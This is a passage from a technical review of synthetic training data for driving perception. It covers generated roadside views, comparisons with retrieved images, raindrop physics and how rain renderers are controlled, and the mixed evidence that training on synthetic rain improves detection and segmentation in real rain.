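3. A pretrained video model fills the gaps and produces the seven views. The team adapted it using a car with real cameras that had driven through the same junction.
4. The program converts the roadside boxes into the chosen car's coordinates, where they serve as labels.

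One roadside recording can therefore provide training images from the viewpoint of every car that drove through. The positions and movements of other road users come from real traffic, so nobody has to invent them. The images are far from exact copies of what a real camera records. When the team generated the view from a car that carried real cameras and ran the same segmentation network on the generated and real images, the network gave 63.9% of the pixels the same class.

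They then added generated frames to the real training set and tested three 3D detectors on real images from the junction. The table gives mAP for six classes.

| Generated frames added, as a share of real ones | BEVFormer | StreamPETR | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| 10% | 44.6 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| 20% | 46.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| 50% | 47.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 60% | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
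| 100% | 45.8 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

The headline gains of 3.3 to 3.4 points with 50% added frames are probably somewhat inflated. Two detectors lost about two points when the share of added frames rose from 50% to 60%. Such a small change in the training set is unlikely to cause that drop, so it is probably random variation between runs, and choosing the best row afterwards favours results that this variation has raised. All 15 combinations beat their real-only baselines, by an average of 2.0 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But Zhang and colleagues do not give the training length, so some of the improvement may come from extra updates.

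All 89 recordings, including the nine set aside for testing, come from the same junction. As in the Korean digital-twin study, the detector's test images show places that also appear in its training data. The results show that roadside cameras can improve detection at a junction where a car has already recorded real images, but they don't show whether the images would help elsewhere.

### Retrieved photographs as a comparison

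When a generator helps because it was pretrained on other images, a developer could instead train on those images directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options for image classification. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training set, LAION-2B, was public and contains two billion captioned internet images.

One study compared generated images of each class with matching images retrieved from LAION-2B on five tasks, such as telling aircraft models or flowers apart. For each source, it kept the 30% of images that best fitted the class name and used them to fine-tune a CLIP model. Retrieved images did at least as well as the same number of generated ones on every task, and generated images sometimes lowered accuracy.

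Generated images helped most on aircraft. A simple classifier on CLIP's features had an accuracy of 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved images. Matching the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved images took about 500,000 generated ones, or 33 times as many. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

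To find out why, Geng and colleagues used SDEdit to redraw retrieved photographs from noisy copies, which added the generator's artifacts but largely kept the content. Any amount of redrawing lowered accuracy for aircraft, but even heavily altered photographs worked better than fully generated images. The harm therefore came partly from the artifacts and partly from wrong content. For example, many generated images of an Airbus A320 had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, details a classifier needs to tell it from other aircraft.

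The objection is therefore largely right when a generator produces ordinary examples of things already in its training collection. Geng and colleagues suggest instead generating combinations that are rare or absent in that collection. Dream4Drive does something similar by inserting familiar vehicles where the recordings had none.

Retrieval also requires access to a searchable collection that contains suitable images. Geng and colleagues cite a medical study in which images from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on real medical images, were better training data than medical images retrieved from LAION. Most recent generators were trained on private collections, so only the owners of those collections could repeat the comparison.

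The equivalent in driving is to search a fleet's unlabelled recordings for more frames of the rare object. None of the driving studies above compared generated images with frames retrieved this way. The comparison would be less one-sided than the one for aircraft, because a caption was enough to label a LAION image, while a retrieved street scene needs a box around every vehicle and person. A fair test would give both methods the same budget and count both the time spent labelling retrieved frames and the false labels in generated ones.

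### What larger sets and newer generators add

A generator can make any number of images, but the benefit of training on more of them levels off. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) measured average accuracy on 15 image datasets as the number of training images grew.

| Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 250,000 | 63.2% |
| 1 million | 71.0% |
| 2 million | 73.9% |
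| 8 million | 74.6% |
| 64 million | 75.0% |

The first eightfold increase gained 10.7 points, and the next 32-fold increase only 1.1. If a generator keeps producing the same typical scenes, more of its images will repeat what the network has already learned.

Choosing images that are still difficult for the network slows this decline. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) applies this idea to ImageNet. The method beat earlier classifiers trained on generated images while using 56.2 million fewer images and over 30% fewer training steps. On a 100-class version, it needed 4.6 million fewer images and a sixth of the steps. Its classifiers also outperformed ones trained on real photographs by up to 15% on two test sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches. These results partly address the retrieval study by showing that how a developer chooses the images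 matters a great deal. However, the reported comparisons are with other generated sets and ordinary ImageNet training, not with retrieved photographs.

Newer generators have not always produced better training images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on images from each of 13 text-to-image models, then tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator.

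| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifiers had learned their training images well, so poor training does not explain the low scores on photographs. Classes are easier to tell apart in the newer generators' images than in real ones, perhaps because each class looks much the same from picture to picture. Such images may please the person who asked for them but give a classifier few examples of odd angles, clutter or partly hidden objects.

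These models generate images from text alone, whereas a driving generator also receives boxes, maps or depth from a recorded scene, which ensures some variety in its images. The result still shows the risk of judging a generator by its own output. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* found that the error on generated images gives at least a rough idea of the error on real ones, but across these 13 generators, lower error on generated images mostly went with higher error on real ones. A developer who tested only on generated images would choose SDXL Turbo, whose classifier scored 99.2% on them but 10.3% on photographs.

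## Can the size of a raindrop be controlled?

Hammam and colleagues also doubted whether generative models allow control over details such as the size of raindrops. A developer has control if the measured result matches the request. Rain suits this test because a request for 10 millimetres per hour has an exact meaning. In one hour, that rain would cover level ground with 10 mm of water.

### Drop sizes in real rain

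Every shower contains drops of many sizes. In 1948 Marshall and Palmer, at McGill University in Montreal, described the mixture with an exponential law:

N(D) = N₀ · exp(−Λ · D), with N₀ = 8,000 per cubic metre per millimetre and Λ = 4.1 · R^(−0.21) per millimetre.

N(D) is the number of drops of diameter D per cubic metre of air per millimetre of diameter, and R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. The number of drops wider than D is (N₀ / Λ) · exp(−Λ · D). The table gives the results per cubic metre.

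| Rain rate | All drops | Wider than 1 mm | Wider than 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h | 2,700 | 150 | 8 |
| 50 mm/h | 4,400 | 730 | 120 |

Rain that is ten times as heavy contains only 1.6 times as many drops, but 15 times as many drops wider than 2 mm. A program that simulates heavier rain by drawing more of the same streaks leaves out most of this change.

The law describes an average and overstates the number of very small drops. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, instead fitted a gamma distribution to measured rain:

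p(D) is proportional to D^(μ−1) · exp(−D / θ).

Here μ sets the shape of the distribution and θ its scale, and both depend on the rain rate. When μ = 1, the distribution is exponential again. With either distribution, controlling drop size in realistic rain means controlling the whole range of sizes and their frequencies, usually through the rain rate.

### What a camera records of falling rain

A drop's width in the image is the focal length in pixels times its diameter, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 2 mm drop 5 metres away is 2,000 × 0.002 / 5 = 0.8 pixels wide. It falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so during an exposure of 10 milliseconds it moves 65 mm and leaves a streak 26 pixels long. (The speeds that Wang and colleagues fitted to their measurements are lower, 5.7 metres per second for this drop, which would shorten the streak to 23 pixels.)

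The streak is also faint. The drop covers any one point on its path for only a small part of the exposure. Wang and colleagues therefore set the streak's opacity to

D / (V × T),

where V is the speed and T the exposure time. For the 2 mm drop, this is 2 / 65, or 3%. The opacity falls further once the drop is narrower than a pixel, to about 2.5% at 5 metres. If the drop is 100 grey levels brighter than the road behind it, the streak brightens the road by only two or three levels.

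Larger drops leave longer streaks. With Wang and colleagues' speeds, a 1 mm drop at 5 metres leaves a 14-pixel streak and a 3 mm drop leaves a 30-pixel streak. But exposure time matters at least as much. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) used an exposure of 2 milliseconds for KITTI's camera and assumed 5 milliseconds for the nuScenes cameras. At those exposures, the 26-pixel streak shrinks to 5 or 13 pixels. Developers therefore need to set the exposure as well as the drop size to control how the streaks look.

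Most drops leave no visible streak at all. For KITTI's camera, Tremblay and colleagues calculated that only 0.7% of drops cover a pixel or more at 5 mm/h, and 1.24% at 50 mm/h. The others blend into a haze. The share of an object's light that gets through the haze is

exp(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d),

with the distance d in kilometres. For a car 100 metres away, that is 91% at 5 mm/h and 65% at 50 mm/h. The formula contains the rain rate but no drop size, so two showers with the same rate and different drops produce the same haze.

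### Drops on the glass

The same 2 mm drop appears much larger on a windscreen 5 cm in front of the lens, where it spans 2,000 × 0.002 / 0.05 = 80 pixels, or about 150 once flattened against the glass. Its outline is blurred because the camera focuses on the distant road. Tremblay and colleagues saw no falling rain in the rainy nuScenes photographs they examined, but they did see unfocused drops on the lens.

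If a lens has an opening 3 mm wide, light from a distant point reaches it as a beam 3 mm wide. A wet patch 2 mm wide in the middle of the beam diverts (2/3)², or 44%, of the light. A 1 mm patch diverts 11%, and a 4 mm patch diverts all of it. Whether a car behind the drop looks slightly hazy or disappears therefore depends on the drop's size, so size matters far more on the glass than in the air.

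Water bends light according to Snell's law:

sin(angle in air) = 1.33 × sin(angle in water),

with both angles measured from the perpendicular to the surface. Light that meets water at 45 degrees continues at 32 degrees. Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, showed that a falling drop therefore acts as a wide-angle lens. It gathers light from almost half of its surroundings, so its brightness depends little on what is directly behind it. Against a dark building, a drop usually looks bright because much of its light comes from the sky.

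A drop on glass has one flat side and one curved side. *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (Hao, You and colleagues, 2026) added such drops to Cityscapes photographs with a method first presented in 2019. For each pixel covered by a drop, the program follows a ray backwards from the camera. The ray bends as it enters the water and again as it leaves, then hits the photograph, which stands upright behind the glass. The pixel takes the colour at that point.

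Near the rim, the ray may hit the curved surface from inside at more than 49 degrees. Snell's law then has no solution, and the surface reflects the ray back into the water. The program paints these pixels black, which reproduces the dark rims of real drops on glass. A falling spherical drop has no such rim, because a ray that enters a sphere always reaches the other side at an angle small enough to leave.

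Finally, the program blurs the drops with a disk 7 to 20 pixels wide. The user sets the radius of the curved surface, the angle at which it meets the glass, the number of drops and the distance to the glass. The user can therefore control drop size directly, but Hao and colleagues chose very large drops. Surface radii of 0.8 to 1.5 cm and angles of 30 to 45 degrees give drops 8 to 21 mm wide. Even the smallest contains as much water as six or seven raindrops 2 mm wide, so the dataset mainly shows drops that have merged.

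### What rain renderers and CARLA let the user set

Programs that simulate drops one by one generally take physical quantities as input. Garg and Nayar built one in 2006 to add rain to photographs and videos. According to Columbia University's *Rain Rendering Pipeline*, the user supplies a rough depth map, the light sources, and the camera and rain settings. A particle system then works out where the drops fall, and the program accounts for drop size when it draws each streak. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) introduced a renderer for rain rates up to 200 mm/h, which Tremblay and colleagues extended.

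In the extended version, the user enters a rain rate, and a simulator places all drops wider than 1 mm according to statistics recorded in Ottawa. For each drop, the program picks the best match from 20 streaks, each stored in ten versions because drops wobble as they fall. It stretches the streak along the drop's path, allowing for the car's speed, and blurs it according to the drop's distance. The brightness is less certain than the size because the program must estimate the light around each drop from the photograph.

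Simpler programs draw streaks without simulating any water. *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation* (2025) describes streaks with random number, length, angle and thickness, with the thickness ranging from 3 to 7, apparently in pixels. A 2 mm drop would have to pass within about 1.3 metres of the 2,000-pixel camera's lens to leave even the thinnest of these streaks. The settings give precise control over the drawing, but they don't correspond to any particular rain.

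CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100 with no physical unit, and separate settings control puddles and wetness. To find out what rain rate a setting of 60 represents, a developer has to compare the renders with measured rain. Kim, Jeon and Lim (2023) show what such a calibration involves in *Challenges of YOLO-Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain*, although they drew their own rain over finished CARLA images rather than calibrating the simulator's setting.

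They relied on an earlier experiment with photographs of real rain at 10, 15, 25 and 30 mm/h. The experimenters drew between 10 and 5,000 drops on an image and noted which numbers made it similar enough to each photograph. A straight line through the results gave

rain rate = 0.03 × number of drops + 3.88.

The fitted line explains 84% of the variation, but it gives a rate of 3.88 mm/h for an image with no drops. Kim and colleagues also used it for rates up to 100 mm/h, more than three times the highest rate measured. At 100 mm/h, it gives about 3,200 drops. The line sets only the number of drops, although in real rain their sizes change too.

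### Words and strength values

Text-guided models are prompted with phrases such as "heavy rain", which have no fixed meaning. US meteorologists call rain heavy above 7.6 mm/h. Tremblay and colleagues call 5 mm/h "very light", and one study of car sensors used 25 mm/h for moderate rain and 100 mm/h for heavy rain. A model trained on captions from many writers learns a mixture of these meanings.

Models can still put phrases such as "medium rain" and "heavy rain" in the right order. Jöckel and Seifert, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, asked ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, to add low, medium and heavy rain to a photograph of a traffic sign, with different winds. They judged by eye that this worked quite well, but when they asked for dirt or steam on the lens, the picture did not seem to change. Wang and colleagues tried a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It produced convincing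 rain but changed other parts of the scene, even though they had told it not to, and it offered no numerical control over the rain.

Another approach is to train a model on numbers instead of words. *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WeatherWeaver, which adds weather to real videos. The user sets a strength for each of six effects: clouds, fog, falling rain, falling snow, puddles and snow on the ground. The strengths can vary continuously, and the user can combine effects or add one without another, such as puddles without falling rain.

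These strengths have no unit, and they came from three sources during training. For videos rendered in Unreal Engine, they were the engine's weather settings. For image pairs from SDXL, a text-to-image model, they were the weights the researchers gave to a weather word in the model's attention layers. For real videos, a vision-language model estimated them after being given rendered examples. A strength of 0.5 may therefore represent different amounts of rain in the three sets, and Lin and colleagues did not compare the strengths in any set with measured rain.

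Lin and colleagues kept only the best 4% of the SDXL image pairs they generated as training data for WeatherWeaver. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly treats this as a filter on WeatherWeaver's output, and cites it as evidence that weather generators are hard to control. Lin and colleagues added the filter because SDXL often ignored the prompt, so the figure is some evidence that this older model was hard to control. But 4% isn't SDXL's success rate, because the team chose that cutoff and some of the rejected pairs may also have been correct.

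### Simulated drops in a learned scene

Physical renderers control the drops well but don't make the street look wet. Tremblay and colleagues therefore combined their renderer with CycleGAN. CycleGAN first makes the photograph look wet and gloomy, and the renderer then adds drops at the chosen rate. In a survey, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

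| Images | Realism | Can the user set the rain rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of rain | 0.77 | No |
| CycleGAN alone | 0.68 | No |
| CycleGAN and simulated drops | 0.52 | Yes |
| Simulated drops alone | 0.44 | Yes |

The most convincing synthetic images were those made without control over raindrop size. CycleGAN also blurred the whole picture, probably because its rainy training photographs had drops on the lens and it could not separate the drops from the scene.

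Newer hybrids put simulated drops into a 3D scene reconstructed from photographs, so the same drop appears correctly from several cameras. *RainyGS* (Dai, Ni and colleagues, 2025) offers intensities from light drizzle to heavy downpour. *WeatherEdit* (2025) represents drops as moving Gaussians. The user sets the number of particles and the size of the space they fill, while properties such as colour vary randomly around chosen values. The space moves with the camera, so the program doesn't have to fill the whole scene with rain.

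Wang and colleagues' method, GSRAIN, connects this kind of scene to measured rain. For a requested rate between 0 and 13 mm/h, it draws drop sizes from the fitted distribution, assigns each drop a speed, and renders nearby drops as streaks and distant ones as haze. Separately, it uses a diffusion model to make the photographs look rainy and rebuilds the scene from them. Because the two parts are independent, the requested rate changes the streaks and haze but not the wetness of the road, which would change with them in real rain.

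| Source | What the user sets | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tremblay and colleagues' renderer | Rain rate, which determines the drop sizes | mm/h |
| Hao and colleagues | Size, shape and number of drops on glass | Centimetres and degrees |
| CARLA | Rain, puddles and wetness | None |
| Text-guided image models | A phrase | None |
| WeatherWeaver | Strength of each effect | None |
| *WeatherEdit* | Number and properties of particles | Number of particles |
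| GSRAIN | Rain rate, which determines the drop sizes | mm/h |

Hammam and colleagues' doubt is therefore justified for models that take words or a strength setting without units, but not for programs that simulate the drops. A developer can combine these programs with a generative model.

### Comparing the request with the result

A renderer places every drop, so it can record their exact sizes, though the drops may not resemble real ones. In an image from a generative model, the drop sizes are unknown until someone measures them.

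Evaluations of weather generators usually don't measure whether the weather has the requested intensity. Wang and colleagues report an FID of 149.1 for GSRAIN, compared with 157.9 for WeatherEdit, but FID doesn't show whether a request for 10 mm/h of rain produced that rate. Lin and colleagues compared WeatherWeaver with other video editors only at a fixed strength of 1.0. A vision-language model rated how well the output matched the requested weather, and WeatherWeaver scored 77 out of 100, against 62 to 70 for the others. To illustrate control of the strength, they show example pictures with more or less fog and stronger or weaker reflections in puddles.

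Control of size would be easiest to measure with drops on glass. Hao and colleagues trained a network to mark the pixels that belong to drops, and it reached an average precision of 0.997 on their own synthetic images. A developer could ask a generator for small drops and then for large ones, run a similar network on the images, and compare the widths of the marked drops with the request. The developer would first have to test the network on real drops, which vary more in shape than the simulated ones.

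Engineers have made the equivalent comparison at facilities that spray real water on cars and sensors. The table gives measurements that ROADVIEW, a European project, took at two of them, CARISSMA in Germany and PAVIN in France.

| Facility | Requested rate (mm/h) | Measured rate (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
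| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

At both facilities, a higher setting always produced more rain, but the amounts were often wrong by a fifth or more. A generator that makes light and heavy rain look convincingly different could also get the amounts wrong.

### Rating artificial rain by its natural equivalent

A test facility can produce the right amount of water but with unrealistic drops. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which cites the ROADVIEW figures, proposes a rating that covers both the amount and the drops. It applies to the rain along a path through a facility and consists of an equivalent natural rain rate, an uncertainty and a score for how realistic the drops are.

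The team measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. At each point, a laser instrument sorted the drops into a table of 32 sizes by 32 speeds. A program compared this table with an average of natural samples that had nearly the same rain rate, taken from over 10,000 one-minute samples collected in Zhengzhou over a year. The realism score w is high if the two tables are similar, and lower if the artificial rain contains combinations of size and speed that the natural rain lacks. The equivalent rate is an average in which realistic points count for more:

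R_eq = Σ (w_i × R_i) / Σ w_i.

Suppose a path has two points, one with a rain rate of 6 mm/h and a realism of 0.6, the other with a rain rate of 12 mm/h and a realism of 0.2. The plain average is 9 mm/h, but the equivalent rate, which weights each point by its realism, is (3.6 + 2.4) / 0.8 = 7.5 mm/h.

The program first bases the uncertainty on how much the rate varies along the path. It then widens the uncertainty if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a sensor responds differently than it does in natural rain. To check the sensor's response, Xia and colleagues pointed a laser scanner at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the number and strength of the reflections with those in RainSense, a set of 728 recordings made in natural rain of known intensity.

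They tested six paths at a single setting, which the facility labels "drizzle".

| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Realism of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

At one setting, the equivalent rain intensity varied from 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h within a strip narrower than a traffic lane. The paths with the most water had the least realistic drops. In many places, the nozzles made too many small, slow drops, whereas in natural rain larger drops fall faster.

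Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, but path V had the most realistic drops, so the choice depends on how a developer weighs the three parts of the rating. Path VI, which lies between IV and V, may also look steadier than it is, because its figures are averages of theirs and averaging evens out local differences. The team did not test a heavier setting.

The method rates sprayed water, but much of it would also work for images. A renderer can supply the table of drop sizes and speeds directly, but a generated image has no such table, so only the sensor check could be used. A developer could run a perception network on generated images for which 10 mm/h of rain was requested and on camera images of natural rain at that rate, then compare how confidently it detects the same kind of object. The camera images in RainSense could serve as the reference, but only up to 20 mm/h, so they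 could not be used to check images requested to show a downpour.

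## Does training on synthetic rain help in real rain?

Hammam and colleagues preferred edited photographs because they keep the real street and its labels, so only the added effect can be wrong. A strong effect can still make a label wrong, for example when added fog hides a labelled cyclist. Several teams have trained networks on photographs with artificial rain and tested them on photographs of real rain.

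### Finding a weak spot and choosing an effect

Hammam and colleagues first test a trained network in different conditions. For a detector, they record the share of real objects it misses, the share of its boxes that are false alarms, and its mAP. If the network does worse in rain, they choose a rain effect to add to the training photographs. Their effects use a depth map to place fog around objects and a class map to put reflections on the road.

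They describe two ways to tune the effect. A developer can try different drop sizes, numbers and reflectivities, and keep the setting that gives the best network. Alternatively, a developer can train a small classifier to tell the network's internal features for clear photographs from its features for real bad weather, then keep the edits whose features resemble those for real bad weather. Finally, the network trains further on a mix of original and edited photographs. The team reports no results from either search, so its experiments don't show whether drop size matters.

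### Results on Zenseact and ACDC

For object detection, the team used the Zenseact Open Dataset, a European collection of 100,000 images. They trained a detector on 2,000 clear-weather photographs and tested it on 1,000 clear-weather and 1,000 rainy ones. The rain tag covered downpours and roads still wet after a shower.

| Training images | mAP, clear | mAP, rain | False alarms, rain | Missed objects, rain |
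|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 24.5 | 22.1 | 37.2% | 45.0% |
| With mirrored copies | 25.7 | 23.3 | 35.1% | 43.9% |
| With mirrored copies and rain edits | 25.9 | 23.7 | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| Each photograph in one batch with three rain edits | 26.3 | 23.9 | 34.5% | 43.2% |

Hammam and colleagues report their best result as an 8% improvement in rain, which is 1.8 points. Mirroring the photographs alone, which adds no rain, gave 1.2 of those points. The best detector also gained 1.8 points in clear weather, so it remained 2.4 points worse in rain. The edits seem to have made the detector slightly better overall without making it less sensitive to rain.

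Segmentation changed much more. On 100 rainy ACDC photographs, mIoU rose from 37.4 to 53.6, while on 100 clear Cityscapes photographs it fell from 72.8 to 64.8. But the training data included 300 real photographs from ACDC, and the team does not state what weather they showed or whether the first network also trained on them. In the original ACDC tests, 100 labelled photographs raised a similar network's score by 9 points. The real photographs could therefore account for much of the 16-point gain.

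### Simulated drops in 2020

Tremblay and colleagues had run a similar test four years earlier with their rain renderer. They further trained a detector on 1,000 nuScenes photographs with added rain, then tested it on 609 photographs of real rain. They also tried using a second network to remove the rain from each test image, leaving the detector unchanged.

| Method | mAP, clear | mAP, real rain |
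|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Trained with simulated drops | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| Trained with CycleGAN's rain | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| Trained with both | 30.6 | 19.7 |
| Rain removed from the test images | 32.6 | 18.3 |

Here the benefit was mostly specific to rain. Training on simulated drops raised the detector's score by 3.4 points in rain and only 1.0 in clear weather. This detector also did better than the one trained on CycleGAN's images, although people had rated CycleGAN's rain as much more realistic. Making the street look wet as well barely improved the detector.

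Training on simulated raindrops raised the segmentation score on real rain from 18.7 to 25.6, but only 25 rainy photographs had labels. The simulated drops did not help a depth-estimation network, which learns by matching successive video frames, where a streak in one frame has no counterpart in the next. Tremblay and colleagues called the improvements "still quite modest".

### Thirty-five sets of edits

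In A-BDD, Assion and colleagues applied every effect to the same 1,820 photographs, so individual effects can be compared. They took a segmentation network trained on BDD100K and trained a separate copy on each of the 35 edited sets. The table gives mIoU on real rain from ACDC, with averages calculated from the published scores for the five strengths of each effect.

| Effect | Lowest | Highest | Average |
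|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | | | 50.7 |
| Rain streaks | 51.4 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| Wet street, with lens drops at the two highest strengths | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 50.7 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Overcast sky | 50.3 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Puddles | 50.4 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Dense fog | 49.3 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Streaks, wet street, lens drops and fog together | 48.4 | 49.9 to 50.8 at the three lowest strengths | 49.9 |

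The best set gained 1.4 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 2.8%. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the team trained each copy for 30 epochs and kept the epoch that scored best on the test images. Even the sunny edits, which are unlikely to have taught the network anything about rain, raised the average by 0.3 points.

Only the rain streaks raised the score noticeably. The sets with streaks also include the overcast effect, so they should be compared with the overcast sets, and they scored 0.9 points higher on average. Adding wet streets raised the overcast score by 0.3 points, and adding puddles lowered it by 0.2.

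The strongest mixture of effects did the most harm, possibly because it no longer looked like rain. A classifier trained on real weather photographs labelled more than 91% of the images in the three strongest mixed sets as fog. Sets further from ACDC's rain, as measured by FID, tended to give lower scores, but FID did not identify the best set.

### How CascadeRS draws rain

Tijink and colleagues put more effort into the road surface with their method, CascadeRS, which needs no training of its own. Two existing networks estimate depth in the photograph and mark the road and sidewalk. A program then adds four effects in sequence.

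1. **Reflections.** The program finds the highest row of the image that contains ground and mirrors the picture above it downwards. It blurs the mirrored picture, makes it stronger near bright areas such as the sky, and blends it into the ground.
2. **Puddles.** A random pattern with smooth, irregular patches decides where water collects, and the program keeps only the patches on the ground. Each puddle gets its own reflection, distorted by waves and by ripples from falling drops.
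3. **Fog.** Distant objects fade towards a uniform grey, faster in heavier rain. A thin layer of mist also lies just above the road.
4. **Streaks.** The program stretches random dots into lines on ten layers at different distances. Near streaks are longer, thicker and brighter than far ones.

The blend in the first step is

new pixel = (1 − α) × photograph + α × reflection,

where α reaches 0.75 on the ground. If a road pixel has a grey level of 80 and the mirrored sky above it has 200, the result is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 200 = 170, before the adjustment for brightness. A dark road can thus become nearly as bright as the sky. A single mirror line works well for the sky and distant buildings but only roughly for nearby objects, since a pedestrian's real reflection starts at her feet.

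One intensity setting from 0 to 100 controls all four steps. It has no physical unit, and no setting specifies drop size.

### What 77 people thought of it

Tijink and colleagues asked 77 people to compare CascadeRS with three other methods: the 2019 physics-based renderer; Cityscapes-Rain, which adds streaks and fog; and TPSeNCE, a GAN that makes streets look wet. When people rated single images from 1 to 5, CascadeRS and TPSeNCE did equally well, with about 60% of ratings at 4 or 5. Images of real rain scored highest.

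People also ranked four versions of the same street, with 4 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. CascadeRS received 2,015 points, TPSeNCE 1,718, Cityscapes-Rain 1,604 and the physics-based renderer 1,131. The comparison favored TPSeNCE, because the team removed TPSeNCE's visibly faulty images but did not filter those from CascadeRS. In a separate ranking of CascadeRS's stages, streaks and fog alone received 1,073 points, adding reflections raised the score to 1,272, and adding puddles raised it to 1,351.

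The team gave the same ranking task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, which preferred Cityscapes-Rain. A developer who used it instead of human judges would have picked a different method, and the training results below suggest that method is the worse of the two.

### Training on CascadeRS

The team trained two segmentation networks, SegFormer-B2 and GCNet, on Cityscapes with some of its photographs altered to look rainy. They tested both networks on real rain from ACDC and on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. The frequency-weighted IoU in the table weights each class by its share of the pixels. The SegFormer row with 30% rain is an average of five runs.

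| Network and training images | mIoU, real rain | Frequency-weighted IoU, real rain | mIoU, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, no rain | 42.59 | 78.24 | 68.13 |
| SegFormer, 9% Cityscapes-Rain | 38.82 | 77.53 | 68.86 |
| SegFormer, 9% CascadeRS | 42.65 | 80.59 | 66.79 |
| SegFormer, 30% CascadeRS | 42.15 | 80.03 | 67.05 |
| GCNet, no rain | 35.46 | 72.41 | 71.56 |
| GCNet, 30% CascadeRS | 39.25 | 78.61 | 70.31 |

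Training with 9% synthetic rain hardly changed SegFormer's mIoU but raised its frequency-weighted score by more than two points. GCNet improved on both measures. Adding more synthetic rain did not help. GCNet's frequency-weighted score was 79.58 with 9% rain, a point higher than with 30%.

The mIoU gives all 19 classes the same weight, while the other score weights them by size:

frequency-weighted IoU = Σ (g_i / n) × IoU_i.

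Here g_i is the number of pixels in class i, and n is the total number of labelled pixels. Four classes show why SegFormer's two scores diverged with 30% synthetic rain. The last two columns give each class's contribution in points.

| Class | Share of pixels | Change in IoU | Effect on mIoU | Effect on frequency-weighted IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 14.81% | +10.5 | +0.55 | +1.55 |
| Sidewalk | 5.74% | +13.0 | +0.68 | +0.74 |
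| Bus | 0.23% | −13.3 | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Bicycle | 0.08% | −10.8 | −0.57 | −0.01 |

In mIoU, the losses on buses and bicycles cancel the gains on road and sidewalk. The losses barely affect the frequency-weighted score, because sky, vegetation, buildings and road make up 86% of the pixels. Detecting the edge of a wet road more accurately makes a car safer, but not if the car misses cyclists, and the frequency-weighted score would hardly change if it did.

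The losses are less certain than the gains. Scores for rare classes vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6.6 to 7.8 points for trains, riders and motorcycles. Tijink and colleagues report repeated runs only for SegFormer with synthetic rain, so it is unclear how much chance affected the comparison network's bus score. Road and sidewalk scores rose strongly in both SegFormer and GCNet, by 19 and 23 points in the latter. Bicycle scores fell in both, though by only 4 points in GCNet.

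Synthetic rain did not consistently help object detection. The team trained a detector with a DINOv2 backbone on the 9% mix and, separately, on all of Cityscapes plus a complete rainy copy. The differences were small, and no version reliably improved detection in real rain without lowering the score on Cityscapes. The researchers point out that the detector covers eight classes of vehicles and people, while synthetic rain had mainly helped with the ground. The older detector in the 2020 test improved with synthetic rain, but it was much weaker at the start.

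### Falling drops or wet roads

Tijink and colleagues also added their effects one at a time to test images and ran existing segmentation networks on them. Reflections lowered the scores much more than streaks did, and puddles lowered them slightly further. The images were synthetic and the networks were not retrained, so the test shows only which effects impair segmentation in CascadeRS's version of rain. Its reflections replace up to three quarters of the road's colour, which is bound to have a strong effect.

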